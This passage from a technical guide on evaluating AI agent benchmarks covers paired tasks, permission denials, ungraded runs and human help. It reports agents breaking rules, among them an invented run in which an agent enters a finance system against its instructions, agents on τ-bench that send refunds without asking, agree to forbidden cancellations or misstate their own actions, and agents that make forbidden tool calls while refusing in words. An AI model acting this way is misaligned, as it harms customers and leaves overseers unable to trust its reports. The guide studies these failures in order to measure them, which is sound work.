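A better rule would score the refund request in two versions that are identical except that the ticket is refundable in one and non-refundable in the other. In the refundable version, the agent passes if it completes the refund, and a refusal is an ordinary failure. In the non-refundable version, it must meet three conditions:

1. It never attempts the refund.
2. It tells the customer the real reason, which is that the ticket is non-refundable.
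3. The harness's log shows that it looked up the booking and received the ticket's terms before it declined.

The agent gets credit for the pair only if it passes both versions. The table shows how different agents would fare, assuming they make no other mistakes.

| Agent | Refundable version | Non-refundable version, database check only | Non-refundable version, all three conditions | Credit for the pair |
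|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | Fail | Pass | Fail | No |
| Declines without looking | Fail | Pass | Fail | No |
| Looks up the booking, then always declines | Fail | Pass | Pass if it gives the real reason | No |
| Always issues the refund | Pass | Fail | Fail | No |
| Follows the ticket's terms | Pass | Pass | Pass | Yes |

An agent that always declines earns no credit under this rule, however good its reasons sound. Without pairs, it can score as high as the share of tasks where declining is right, which was 38% for the original τ-bench airline tasks. The third condition also catches runs that crashed before their first action, since they leave the database unchanged too.

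The same method works for the other kinds of task. For an impossible request, one version lacks the necessary tool. For a missing fact, one version omits the fact, and the simulated user must be able to answer when the agent asks for it. For a decision that belongs to an employee, the refund can be just above the approval limit in one version and just below it in the other.

If a benchmark requires a reason, its scorer must read what the agent wrote. Matching keywords is easy, but an agent could pass by listing every possible reason, much as the data-printing agent did on τ-bench. Model judges are unreliable at this. When Peng and colleagues gave their 60 reviewed decisions to three models, the models' estimates of how often agents used invalid evidence at the stopping points ranged from 30% to 72%, compared with the experts' unweighted 45%. On the 34 decisions where all three models agreed,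 they matched the experts 88% of the time. Accepting those verdicts and sending the rest to people would roughly halve the human reading, but about one in eight of the accepted verdicts would be wrong.

If a benchmark requires evidence that the agent discovered the obstacle, its author must anticipate every legitimate way to discover it. Otherwise, an agent that finds it another way becomes a false failure. The author should drop the requirement if the request itself reveals the obstacle, because the agent then has nothing to look up. The evidence should also come from the harness. In DMAIC-Bench, the agents wrote their own record of analyses, and one script could run both the check and the forbidden analysis, so the record doesn't prove that the agent read the result of the check before going on. A check is also not enough by itself, because the agent still took the wrong route in 201 of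 the 272 stopping decisions where it had reported the relevant values correctly.

Testing tasks in pairs at least doubles the number of runs, and people have to confirm that the right decision differs between the two versions. Liu and Han set aside 134 pairs in which the missing information mattered only for a lookup or, in two cases, a login. Making no change was right in both versions of these pairs, so an agent that never acted would have scored 100% on them. They then checked the remaining 231 pairs by hand and removed 8 that were constructed incorrectly. In another 27, part of the request could be carried out without the missing information, so an agent that did only that part was arguably right.

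Pairs that depend on a written policy are harder to confirm, because careful readers may disagree about what the policy forbids. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* identifies seven airline tasks in τ²-bench with loopholes of this kind. The benchmark's maintainers later revised all seven tasks but left the policy unchanged.

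## Permission denials and blocked environments

An agent can be willing and able to do a task but still be blocked. A person may reject one of its actions, a password may have expired, or a website may require proof that the visitor is human. Most graders check only the final state, so a blocked run usually scores zero, as it would if the agent had made a mistake. If the agent ignores the block and finishes anyway, these graders usually record a pass.

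### What blocks look like in the transcript

The table lists common blocks. The last column applies if the task needed the blocked action and the grader checks only the final state.

| Block | What the transcript shows | Usual score |
|---|---|---|
| A person or policy rejects a request for approval | A tool result reporting the rejection, sometimes with a reason | Zero |
| Nobody answers a request for approval | An automatic denial, or a long gap that ends at the time limit | Zero, or no score if the benchmark leaves timeouts ungraded |
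| The tool is outside the agent's role | A "forbidden" error, or nothing if the harness never offered the tool | Zero |
| Credentials are missing or have expired | An "unauthorized" error or a login page | Zero |
| A network rule stops the connection | A timeout or failed address lookup, much as if the website were down | Zero |
| A website shows a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated visitors | The puzzle in place of the expected page, perhaps only in a screenshot | Zero |
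| A service limits how often the agent can call it | A "too many requests" error, or only a delay if the harness retries by itself | Zero, or no score if the delay causes an ungraded timeout |

Some of these traces are easy to lose. For example, Inspect's quick log summaries leave out images, so they don't show a CAPTCHA that appears only in a screenshot.

Approval requests tend to leave better records. In Inspect, an operator can require a person or code to approve certain tool calls. According to UK AISI's *Tool Approval*, the approver can approve a call, modify it, reject it, escalate it to another approver or terminate the run. If the approver rejects a call, Inspect tells the model why, and the run normally continues. Inspect logs the decision as a separate event. UK AISI's *inspect ai.event* lists the event's fields, which include the proposed call, the approver's name, the decision,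 any modified call and the explanation.

The number of "reject" decisions can still differ from the number of calls that somebody meant to block. Inspect rejects any call that the approval policy doesn't cover, so an operator who writes a rule for the shell but forgets the file reader blocks the file reader by accident. If an approver chooses "modify" but supplies no modified call, the tool doesn't run, yet the event records "modify".

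Some agents, such as OpenAI's Codex CLI, run their own tools. For these, Inspect applies the approval policy to each model response before the agent receives it. Rejecting one tool call discards every call in the response, and three rejected responses in a row end the run. UK AISI warns that a call approved earlier in a rejected response is recorded as approved even though it never ran.

A run with no person present needs a rule for permission requests that nobody will answer. Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, checks each tool call against a series of rules. If none of them decides the call, the SDK normally passes the decision to the developer's program. Anthropic says that in a mode called "dontAsk", the SDK denies the call instead. Anthropic also notes that an agent may lose a turn by trying a tool it isn't allowed to use. On a benchmark with a turn limit, a few denials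 could therefore cause a failure that makes the agent look too slow.

According to Anthropic, a deny rule in a settings file that the SDK loads still applies in the SDK's most permissive mode, so a file left over on the test machine could block part of a task. A copy of the SDK's documentation at Tessl shows that the final message of a run lists the denied calls, with each tool's name, identifier and input. The list has no field for the reason, so a reader can't tell from the list alone whether a denial was deliberate or came from a forgotten setting.

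### A decision procedure for blocked runs

The score for a blocked run should depend on whether the task was possible and on how the agent responded to the block. A reviewer can work through these steps:

1. List the permissions the agent had in that run, including its tools, credentials and network access, and whether anyone was available to approve requests.
2. Decide whether a competent agent could have finished with those permissions. If not, the task was broken for that run. Count it separately and leave it out of the success rate.
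3. If the task was possible, classify the run by what the agent did after the block:
   - If it found a permitted route and finished, the run is a success.
   - If it stopped and reported the block accurately, the run is a failure, but the reviewer should record the report.
   - If it gave up without an accurate report, the run is an ordinary failure.
   - If it acted against the denial, the run is a failure and a violation, whatever the final state.

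An agent can also ignore a permission denial on a broken task. The reviewer should record that violation too, or it will be lost when the task is excluded.

The second step is the hardest. If any agent has passed with the same permissions and without breaking a rule, the task is possible. If every agent has failed, the task may be impossible or just difficult, and someone has to try it with exactly the agent's permissions to find out. The answer can also change between runs, because credentials expire and rate limits depend on traffic. The check is worthwhile because auditors have found CAPTCHA walls and impossible tasks in published benchmarks.

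Whether an action goes against a denial depends on what the denial covered. If a service rejects a request because it has received too many, the agent is meant to wait and try again. If a person has refused to let the agent delete a folder, deleting it by any other means defies that decision. But if a rule bars only one tool, using another permitted tool is legitimate. The approver's explanation may be the only evidence of which kind of denial it was, which is a good reason to keep it in the log.

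Four invented runs show how the procedure works. A company asks an agent for the total of a supplier's September invoices. The agent's role doesn't include access to the finance system, and its instructions forbid it to enter without access. The agent is allowed to read a folder with a monthly export, which normally contains the same figures. The grader checks only the total.

| Run | What happens | Possible with these permissions? | Result under the procedure | Grader's result |
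|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The finance system denies access. The agent finds the export and gives the right total. | Yes | Success | Pass |
| B | The agent reports that it has no access and stops without checking the folder. | Yes | Failure, block reported | Fail |
| C | The agent enters the finance system against its instructions and gives the right total. | Yes | Failure and violation | Pass |
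| D | The export is missing that month. The agent reports this and the denial, then stops. | No | Broken task | Fail |

The grader would report a success rate of 50%. Under the procedure, the agent succeeded in one of the three attempts where the task was possible, or 33%, with one violation and one broken task listed separately. If an employee had granted access in run B and the agent had then finished, that success would count as assisted.

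### Successes that break a rule

Run C is a false success, because the agent got the right total by breaking a rule. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) describes a closely related case, "state-invalid correct", in which the agent gives the right answer but bases it on evidence it had no permission to use, such as a sales record that the employee it is answering for can't open. Flynt's software uses the access rules and a log of what the agent retrieved to score the answer and the path to it separately, and it can lower the combined score for violations. For questions about what an employee could have known, the answer counts for 40% of the combined score by default, so a right answer could still score 0.4 before that penalty even if its path scored zero. Anyone who considers a violation disqualifying should therefore read the two scores separately.

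*Beyond Task Completion*, from March 2026, estimates how often agents pass τ-bench after going wrong along the way. The researchers ran three models four times on each retail and airline task. A judge model, GPT-5, then read the policy, the expected result and the full transcript of each run. The researchers used six of its yes-or-no judgments to decide whether a success was sound:

- whether the agent's actions followed the policy
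- whether it described the policy correctly
- whether its claims about its own actions were true
- whether it reported data such as prices correctly
- whether it respected the customer's stated wishes
- whether it answered the customer's questions

A run that passed the benchmark but failed any of these checks is a "corrupt success". Between 27% and 78% of successes were corrupt, depending on the model and task type. The table shows these shares and pass^4 before and after the researchers reclassified corrupt successes as failures. The shares for Kimi are calculated from its published success rates.

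| Model | Tasks | Corrupt share of successes | Original pass^4 | Pass^4 without corrupt successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Retail | 27% | 58% | 24% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 27% | 44% | 18% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Retail | 56% | 31% | 4% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Airline | 38% | 28% | 6% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Retail | 76% | 46% | 3% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Airline | 78% | 18% | 2% |

Pass^4 falls to between 2% and 24% because one corrupt run out of four fails the task. The ranking also changes. On the retail tasks, Mistral scored 68% to Kimi's 61% in single runs, but 16% to Kimi's 27% without the corrupt successes.

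In one of Kimi's corrupt successes, a customer changing a flight asked for the refund to go to a travel certificate, and the booking system rejected the request. The agent then sent the $414 to a gift card without asking the customer. The run passed because the expected database happened to list the same gift card.

But most corrupt successes are not of this kind. The researchers read all 131 corrupt successes from the airline tasks and confirmed 124 of them. Only 50 of the 131 involved an action that failed the policy check, and some of those actions were improper offers or unnecessary transfers to an employee. The rest involved only other faults, such as misquoted rules, invented prices or promises that the agent didn't keep. By these counts, the agent took an action that broke the policy in roughly 11% of GPT-5's airline successes, 15% of Kimi's and 29% of Mistral's. These figures are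 a better guide to rule-breaking than the headline range, although invented prices also harm customers who rely on them.

The manual review covered only runs that the judge had flagged, so it can't show how many violations the judge missed. GPT-5 also judged its own runs and may have been lenient with them.

The review also exposed faults in the benchmark. In one airline task, a customer with a family emergency wants to cancel or change a ticket that allows neither. GPT-5 refused both requests and offered her a new booking for $186, which the policy permits. The simulated customer accepted and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent had no chance to make the booking. The run passed because the database was unchanged. If the booking had gone through, the database check would have failed the run, even though the written requirements only forbid the agent to cancel or change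 the old reservation. The task's author had overlooked a new booking as a legitimate way to help the customer.

In a Mistral run on the same task, the agent agreed to the forbidden cancellation and promised a $100 certificate. The customer again accepted and ended the conversation, and this run passed too.

### Attempted and executed violations

The Mistral agent was ready to break a rule, but the database shows no violation. The same thing happens whenever a gate (software that checks each action before it takes effect) blocks a forbidden action. A benchmark then needs to count attempted violations separately from those that took effect.

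*Learning When to Withdraw* (Abouzahra, 2026) tests seven models in a simulation. Each model has prepared several actions, such as purchase orders, when it learns that some evidence has changed or that someone has withdrawn an authorization. For each action, it must decide whether to proceed, withdraw, ask permission or take one of five other options. Abouzahra scored the same replies twice, once as given and once after a gate had replaced every forbidden choice with a withdrawal.

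With the gate on, no model executed a violation, but the attempts were exactly the same as before. On one set of 100 cases, Llama-3.1-8B attempted at least one violation in 83% of runs, and a smaller model that Abouzahra had trained for the task did so in 19%. A results table that showed only executed violations would give both models zero because the gate blocked every attempt. The attempted count reflects the agent's own behavior, so it is the better guide to what would happen if the gate failed or someone deployed the agent without one.

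Neither count is enough without a measure of useful work, because an agent can keep its violations down by declining or checking when it should act. On the same 100 cases, Qwen2.5-7B attempted violations in 31% of runs and another of the trained models in 30%, so they look equally safe. But Qwen chose the option that the policy called for just 57% of the time, compared with 92% for the trained model.

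The perfect result with the gate is weak evidence of how well real gates would work. The simulated gate has access to the same information that defines a violation, whereas a real one has incomplete information and will miss some violations. Abouzahra was also replaying stored replies, so the models never learned that the gate had blocked them, and the experiment can't show whether they would have looked for a permitted route, given up or tried again.

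To support both counts, a log must keep the call the model proposed as well as what ran. Inspect keeps both even when an approver modifies a call, by storing the replacement in a separate field.

### Faults of the model and faults of the harness

The harness enforces permissions and reports the result of each tool call to the model. If it reports a rejection unclearly, the model may continue as though the action had succeeded. A single transcript often doesn't show whether the model or the harness was at fault.

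To separate model failures from harness failures, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, tested each of four models in each of four harnesses on the same tasks. They also tested three of the models on two further benchmarks that required image input. They matched tool permissions and resource limits so that a stricter permission setting in one harness would not be mistaken for a weakness in the model. If a failure occurs with one model in every harness, the model is the likely cause, whereas a failure that occurs with every model in one harness probably comes from the harness. A failure in only one combination suggests that the model and harness work badly together.

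They measured task success separately from valid completion, which requires a run to end normally and produce output that can be graded, whether or not it is correct. They also separated runs that ended abnormally from runs that ended normally without gradable output. A permission denial could cause the first by crashing the harness, or the second by preventing the agent from saving its output where the grader reads it.

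The table shows the percentage of valid completions on SWE-bench-45, a set of 45 software repairs that would each take an experienced developer at least an hour.

| Model | DeepAgents | OpenCode | Pi CLI | Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | 99.4 | 99.4 | 94.4 | 99.4 |
| MiniMax M3 | 47.8 | 95.0 | 87.2 | 70.6 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 25.6 | 95.0 | 96.1 | 39.4 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 80.6 | 88.9 | 92.2 | 98.3 |

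Kimi scores 39.4% in Codex CLI, but it reaches 96.1% in Pi CLI, and Codex CLI reaches 98.3% with Qwen. Someone who tested only Kimi in Codex CLI might blame the model or the harness. Zhang and colleagues calculate how much of the shortfall comes from the combination itself. Kimi averages 64.0% across the harnesses, Codex CLI averages 76.9% across the models, and the overall average is 81.8%. If the effects of model and harness were additive, the combination would score 64.0 + 76.9 − 81.8, or 59.1%, about 20 points above its actual score. The size of this gap depends on which other models and harnesses are in the comparison.

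A run can succeed without completing validly, as well as the reverse. In 25 of the 2,880 runs behind this table, the agent fixed the software but the run ended abnormally. A harness that automatically gives such runs zero would wrongly count them as failures.

The opposite happened on ClawMark, a benchmark of office work spread over several days. Kimi completed at least 99% of its runs validly in both Codex CLI and Pi CLI but scored only about 12 out of 100 in each. In OpenCode it scored 70, with 88% valid completions. MiniMax and Qwen scored between 53 and 63 in Codex CLI and Pi CLI, so Kimi's low scores there again came from the combination of model and harness.

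Zhang and colleagues tried to explain the low scores by searching Kimi's ClawMark transcripts for responses in which the model's reasoning mentioned a next action but no tool call or visible text followed. These occurred in 40.5% of the Pi CLI runs and 6.75% of the Codex CLI runs. But within each harness, the affected runs scored less than 1.3 points below the others, so the missing actions explain very little of the low scores.

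## Runs that were never graded, or were dropped

Some runs end without a usable grade. The results file may still list a score for such a run, usually zero, or no score at all, and the published average looks equally plausible either way.

### How a run misses the grader

Most ungraded runs have one of five causes:

- The run has no formal ending. Some benchmarks start the grader only when a particular closing step occurs, and an agent can finish its work without triggering it.
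- The software crashes, for example because the model's provider stops responding or the container in which the agent works goes down.
- Time runs out before the agent declares itself finished.
- The output is unreadable, as when the agent saves its predictions in a malformed file.
- The grader itself fails.

A broken grader can produce the same score as a failed agent. In one task from *AOS-Bench* (2026), a test of how agents manage changing workloads, every grading call failed before judging anything, and the software recorded a zero. None of the 189 recorded runs scored above zero, although some transcripts show that the agent had produced what the task asked for. Other graders in the benchmark needed a testing program that was missing from the agent's container. Some reference solutions installed the program themselves, so they passed when the researchers tried them, but an agent's work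 could not pass. The researchers excluded the affected tasks because these runs don't show what the agents would have scored.

The share of runs that are ungraded or dropped varies widely. In *SkillsBench* (2026), which measures whether written instructions called skills help agents, 78 of 9,396 runs (0.8%) produced no score, 72 of them because a shell command timed out. *SkillsBench* counted all 78 as failures. Treating them differently would have changed the overall success rate by less than one percentage point. Before analysing why agents fail on Terminal-Bench, *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) removed about 27% of the runs because of infrastructure faults such as provider interruptions and sandbox crashes.

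### Three ways to treat an ungraded run

Evaluators can count an ungraded run as a failure, leave it out, or run the task again. The right choice depends on what went wrong.

Suppose an agent makes 50 runs on easy tasks, where it passes 80% of the time, and 50 on hard tasks, where it passes 20%. If the grader scored every run, the success rate would be 50%. Now suppose that 25 of the hard runs crash. If random server faults cause the crashes, they remove 5 runs that would have passed and 20 that would have failed. If instead only failing runs crash, perhaps because an agent that has stopped making progress fills up the memory, the crashes remove 25 failures and no passes.

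| Rule for the 25 crashed runs | Server faults at random | Crashes only in failing runs |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 45 of 100 (45%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |
| Leave out | 45 of 75 (60%) | 50 of 75 (67%) |
| Run again until graded | 50 of 100 (50%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |

Rerunning crashed runs gives the right pass rate when the faults are random, but too high a rate when the agent causes the crashes, because each rerun replaces a failure with another chance to pass. In this example, half of all hard runs crash, so 40% of those that reach the grader pass, and the 25 reruns add 10 passes. Counting crashes as failures is right when the agent causes them and too harsh when the faults are random. Leaving crashed runs out gives the wrong rate in both cases, partly because it removes only hard tasks from the average. A benchmark that runs each task several times can avoid that part of the error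 by averaging the pass rates of the individual tasks.

For this reason, many benchmarks treat an unfinished run according to what stopped it. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), in which agents make programs run faster, scores a timeout or exhausted memory as the agent's failure but replaces runs that the infrastructure interrupted. For eight agents, the researchers list 768 scored runs and 349 left unscored because of faults, including 215 failures of the provider's interface and 108 cancellations. They also had 65 more valid runs than they needed, so they kept the three most recent for each agent and task, whatever their scores. This prevents anyone from rerunning a task until a good result appears and then keeping it. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar safeguard, a record of each rerun beside the run it replaced.

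An agent may also cause damage that looks like an infrastructure fault. In *InfraBench* (2026), agents repair servers and networks, and a bad repair can cut off the machine that the grader needs to inspect. *InfraBench* reruns a task only if the fault occurred before the agent started. If the agent leaves the environment too damaged for the grader to run, *InfraBench* gives the run a zero and reports it separately, so an agent can't get a rerun by breaking the environment.

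Timeouts are harder to classify, because a slow agent or a slow provider can cause one, and the agent may already have done the task. On Terminal-Bench, the grader scores whatever state a timed-out agent leaves behind, and it passed 11.8% of the timed-out runs it graded. Scoring every timeout as zero would have made those runs false failures. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) counts a timeout as the agent's failure when a person has verified that the agent was not converging on a result.

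Whichever rule a benchmark uses for ungraded runs, readers can judge how much it could matter from the fraction of runs that were graded. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) calls this fraction coverage and reports that the grader scored 2,062 of 2,073 planned runs in one set of experiments, or 99.5%. The paper does not treat an unscored run as a refusal or a correct decision not to act.

When coverage is low, the method used earlier for refusals gives a range, by assuming first that every missing run failed and then that every one passed. In the example above, with random server faults, the range would be 45% to 70%. The range can be wide enough to put a finding in doubt. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) measured anchoring, the pull of an initial piece of information on a later answer. Claude Fable 5 gave empty responses in 19.6% of the anchoring runs. The usable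 runs showed an effect of 9.6 percentage points, but under the least favourable assumption about the missing outcomes, the effect was −8.5 points. Nothing suggests that the worst case is true, but the usable runs alone can't establish even the direction of the effect.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) is a public ranking that a Princeton University group created to make agent evaluations more comparable. The group ran several models on τ-bench's airline tasks in two harnesses: Tool-Calling, written for τ-bench, and the Generalist, meant for any benchmark. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) examined the nine models run in both, using the 41 of the 50 tasks whose reference solution reads or changes the database. The Generalist scored 13 points lower overall, and lower for eight of the nine models. A reader could easily have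 concluded that a general-purpose agent is much less accurate.

Liu traced the gap to the way runs ended. τ-bench scores a run only if the agent calls a closing tool, such as a transfer to a human employee, or the simulated customer replies with a stop signal. The Generalist worked through the task by itself, sent the customer one closing message and exited. If it had transferred the customer along the way, the grader ran. Otherwise, the simulated customer usually didn't send the stop signal, and the harness recorded a zero without comparing the databases. As a result, the grader scored 98% of Tool-Calling's runs but only 51% of the Generalist's. The ungraded runs had not hit a step limit, since half of them contained nine actions or fewer.

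HAL had published encrypted records of these runs and the means to decrypt them, so Liu could grade the missing half without running any agent again. He extracted the agent's actions from each record, replayed them in the version of τ-bench that HAL had specified, and applied the benchmark's own scoring rule. Across all its runs on the 41 tasks, the Generalist's success rate rose from 30% to 43%. For the nine models tested in both harnesses, the 13-point gap between the harnesses disappeared.

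The table gives the success rates by model. The Tool-Calling column also shows rates after re-grading, which moved them by at most 2.5 points.

| Model | Tool-Calling | Generalist, published | Generalist, every run graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 49% | 52% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 37% | 50% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 31% | 10% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 38% | 17% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 22% | 20% | 32% |
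| GPT-4.1 | 29% | 20% | 27% |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 34% | 43% |
| o3 | 49% | 20% | 38% |
| o4-mini | 41% | 18% | 38% |

The correction helped the Generalist with every model, but it changed which harness scored higher only for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The Generalist still trails with seven of the nine models, mostly by margins too small to mean much with one or two runs of each task. The two harnesses tie overall because the Generalist has clear leads with Gemini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

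Most of the 13-point rise came from tasks that require only a lookup. As the do-nothing agent showed, an agent can pass these without changing the database, so the additional passes are weak evidence that the agent did anything useful. They still belong in the comparison because Tool-Calling earned passes under the same lenient rule. On tasks that require a change to the database, the Generalist's rate rose only from 28% to 33%, but passes on these tasks are much better evidence of ability. Liu found 23 ungraded runs that passed them, and in each one the agent itself had made the required change. By his per-model figures, these are roughly 30% of the runs that the re-grade turned into passes.

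This finding makes missing grades a simpler explanation for GPT-5's 30% on the airline tasks, which had seemed to show the model changing bookings it should have left alone. HAL's results page, *TAU-bench Airline*, lists GPT-5 at both 48% and 30%, and the lower score is almost certainly the Generalist's. On a task that called for no change, the Generalist could correctly leave the database alone and still receive a zero because the grader never ran.

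Grading every run makes the comparison fairer, but individual grades can still be wrong. HAL's reliability page, *Benchmark*, reports that 24 of the 50 original airline tasks have known problems, including incorrect answer keys and contradictory policies. The harnesses also differ in other ways. For example, Tool-Calling puts the airline's policy directly in the model's instructions, while the Generalist has to open a file to read it. The tie applies only to these two harnesses as HAL built them, so it can't show that generality doesn't lower scores.

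### The grader's actions in the agent's records

To find out which runs the grader had scored, Liu had to deal with another error. In graded runs, HAL recorded the reference solution's actions as the agent's. τ-bench's software lists every action it executes. To grade a run, it resets the database, executes the reference solution, and compares the result with the agent's. This adds the reference actions to the list, which HAL stored in full.

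Liu found the grader's actions in 68% of 2,334 public airline records. In 58 of them, the agent had called no tools, but the record showed the complete correct sequence. Such a record could easily mislead a reviewer looking for false failures, because the agent appears to have done everything right and still received a zero. A model trained on the records would also be trained partly on the answer key.

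Replaying the stored actions unchanged reproduced the recorded score in 70% of the records whose reference solution had at least two ordinary actions. After Liu removed the grader's actions, the figure rose to 92%.

The reference actions are hard to remove because their position varies. They usually come at the end of the record, but when the Generalist had transferred a customer, the grader ran before the harness added its closing message, so they ended up in the middle. In his first audit, published in September 2026, Liu checked only the end of each record. He missed 73 Generalist runs that the grader had scored, and later posted a correction. Labels showing whether the agent, the simulated customer or the grader produced each action would have made this search unnecessary.

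Liu reported both problems to HAL on 3 September 2026, along with a third, which was that HAL's cost column counted some model calls twice. On 7 October the maintainers replied that they had reproduced all three on their own archive and had added notices to the leaderboard. The airline page now describes the Generalist's scores as a lower bound that readers should not compare directly with Tool-Calling's. It also includes an instruction to remove the reference actions before using the records.

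But as of 3 November the maintainers had not replaced the published scores, recalculated the costs or changed the archived records. People who had already downloaded the records or copied a score into a paper would not see the notices. The maintainers of τ-bench, whose code mixes the two sets of actions, had not replied to Liu's report.

### Old runs under new grading code

Re-grading saved runs can repair a score, as it did for the Generalist, but it can also introduce new errors. Liu tested this on τ²-bench, which has a command for scoring old runs with new grading code. He applied four versions of the software to public records and got three different outcomes.

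For the banking tasks, the developers announced a correction to the grader and published the scores before and after it. The correction turned some failures into passes but, in the records Liu re-graded, no passes into failures. It still reversed the order of 4 of the 136 pairs among 17 entries and moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth. A ranking that mixed corrected and uncorrected scores would have placed some models wrongly.

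An earlier release changed the success criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks. When Liu re-graded four older sets of runs, 77 of 800 results changed, some from pass to fail and others from fail to pass. The models' scores changed by −7 to +2.5 points, and GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet swapped places in the ranking. The new criteria may well be better, but old and new scores are not comparable, and the release notes listed the changes but included no warning about this.

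The telecom re-grade was broken. Some telecom runs use a solo mode, without a simulated customer, and the replay needs the tools that would normally belong to the customer. The software recognised this mode by looking for one agent's name. Four files came from a closely related agent with a different name, so the software rebuilt the environment without those tools, and every replayed call to them failed. The command printed warnings but still produced scores, which were 59 to 82 points lower than the originals. The largest drop was from 99% to 17%. A file from the agent whose name the software recognised kept its original score, which confirms that the name check was the cause. A volunteer had proposed a fix, but the maintainers had not adopted it by 3 November.

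### The Rollout Cards audit

HAL's records were public, so an outsider could discover that half the grades were missing. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) examined the code of 50 widely used repositories for testing and training agents, and found that none reported with the headline score how many runs had failed to complete, produced an error or been skipped.

They sorted the repositories by how they handle such events, counting one repository twice because it treats two sets of tests differently. Eleven fold serious failures into the score, 31 drop failures without showing how many, and 9 log them separately from the score. The sample was chosen to cover several kinds of software, so these counts can't be generalized to all agent research. They show that failures would be hard to see, but not whether many occurred.

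When a model judge writes a reply that the software can't interpret, some repositories give the answer a low score and others exclude it. The testing tool promptfoo gives it a zero, and OpenAI's Evals library can give it the lowest score on the judge's scale. FastChat, which runs a well-known chatbot test, marks the answer −1 and removes it before calculating the average. In VisualWebArena, a benchmark of web tasks with images, the error removes the entire task from the results. Two agents with identical abilities could therefore receive different scores because the judge wrote more unusable replies for one of them.

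Masters and colleagues then held published outputs fixed and changed only the reporting rule. The largest difference, 20.9 points, was on MLE-bench, where agents enter machine-learning competitions. The same submissions had a pass rate of 34.2% if a pass meant beating the median competitor and 13.3% if it meant winning a gold medal. On τ-bench, checking the agent's actions instead of the final database changed scores by up to 16.9 points and reversed the ranking of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

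Both of those differences come from the definition of success, not from missing runs. The one comparison that isolates missing runs shows a much smaller effect. Two coding agents based on GPT-4o, SWE-agent and Agentless, attempted the 500 software repairs in SWE-bench Verified. SWE-agent submitted nothing for 50 of them, and Agentless submitted nothing for 4. The gap between them was 15.6 points when missing submissions counted as failures and 13.3 when they were left out. The effect can be far larger when half of one agent's runs lack a grade, as in the HAL case.

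The remedy that Masters and colleagues propose is the rollout card, a package that researchers would publish with a score. ("Rollout" is another word for a run.) It contains:

- a record of each run, with the task, the environment, the agent's messages and tool calls, the results it received, the files it produced, timings, and the ending status
- every reporting rule used to calculate a score, with its version or settings where available
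- a "drops manifest" for each rule, which lists the parts of the record that the rule used and any runs or fields that it filtered out
- any limits on what the researchers could release, for instance because of privacy or licensing

A failure changes the status in the run's record, so a crash can't remove the run from the data. For the SWE-agent result, the manifest would show whether the score included the 50 missing submissions, and a reader who disagreed with that choice could recalculate the score from the same records.

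Complete records also let researchers ask new questions. Masters and colleagues reanalyzed the public results of GAP, a safety benchmark, and found that in 1,002 of the 4,855 runs where the agent's written reply was safe (20.6%), the agent had made a forbidden tool call anyway, usually while refusing in words. A refusal detector that read only the text would have missed these calls.

A card gives other people enough information to find problems, but it can't guarantee that its contents are correct. If the software had already mixed the grader's actions into the agent's record, the card would contain the same mistake. Researchers can also still choose which results to publish.

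### Excluding errors, or reporting both rates

*GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) tests agents on 70 questions about complete spreadsheet files, with five attempts at each question. It excludes any attempt that ends in an error, including a provider failure or a timeout after 60 minutes. But it grades an attempt as an empty response, which can't pass, if the agent reaches the limit of 200 turns or loop-detection software stops it.

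An agent that gets lost slowly can therefore time out and have the attempt excluded, while one that gets lost over many quick turns receives a failure. Suppose an agent passes one attempt at a question, fails two and times out on two. Its pass rate for that question is 33% under this rule, but would be 20% if timeouts counted as failures. Garre and colleagues average the rates across questions, so a hard question keeps its full weight as long as at least one attempt is graded. They don't report how many attempts were excluded, so readers can't work out how much the rule might have affected the leading score, 38.3% for Gemini 4 Argon.

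*Auto-MD-bench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) reports average scores both with invalid runs counted as zero and with them excluded. Its agents build models that predict medical outcomes, and a run is invalid if the agent's file of predictions is missing, unreadable or malformed. One agent, AI Scientist v2, produced 12 invalid runs out of 45. It averaged 0.355 with those runs counted as zero and 0.467 without them. The next-lowest agent, AIDE, had no invalid runs and averaged 0.474, so the gap between the two is 12 points by the first method and less than 1 by the second.

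The agents had a program for checking the format of their files, so the invalid runs were probably due to AI Scientist v2's own errors, and the lower score is the fairer measure of what a user would receive. Judging by the higher score, the agent's predictions seem to have been about as good as AIDE's when it delivered a usable file, unless the failed runs were on harder tasks.

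## What counts as human help, and how to separate it

When an agent passes a task, the success can be partly a person's work. Human help ranges from a one-word reply to an hour of programming, so a count of assisted successes means little unless the reader knows what kind of help people gave.

### Kinds of help

The table lists eight kinds of human help, roughly in order of how much of the work the person does. Choosing among several outputs comes last because it doesn't fit this order, since the person does none of the work but can still raise the reported success rate a great deal.

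| Help | What the person supplies | Effect | Trace in the transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saying "continue" | A restart | Removes a block | A short message |
| Granting a permission | Authority | Removes a block, if the person leaves the action unchanged | An approval event, if the harness logs these |
| Answering a question | A fact | Removes a block, if only the user could know the fact | The question and the answer |
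| Giving a hint | Part of the method | Can change the result | A message |
| Correcting a mistake | A diagnosis or the right step | Can change the result | A message, or nothing if the person edits a file directly |
| Taking over | Some or all of the remaining steps | Can change the result | Often nothing except an unexplained change in the environment |
| Repairing the output afterwards | The finishing work | Changes what the user receives, but not a grade already given | None |
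| Choosing the best of several outputs | A judgment about which one is good | Raises the reported rate without changing any run | None |

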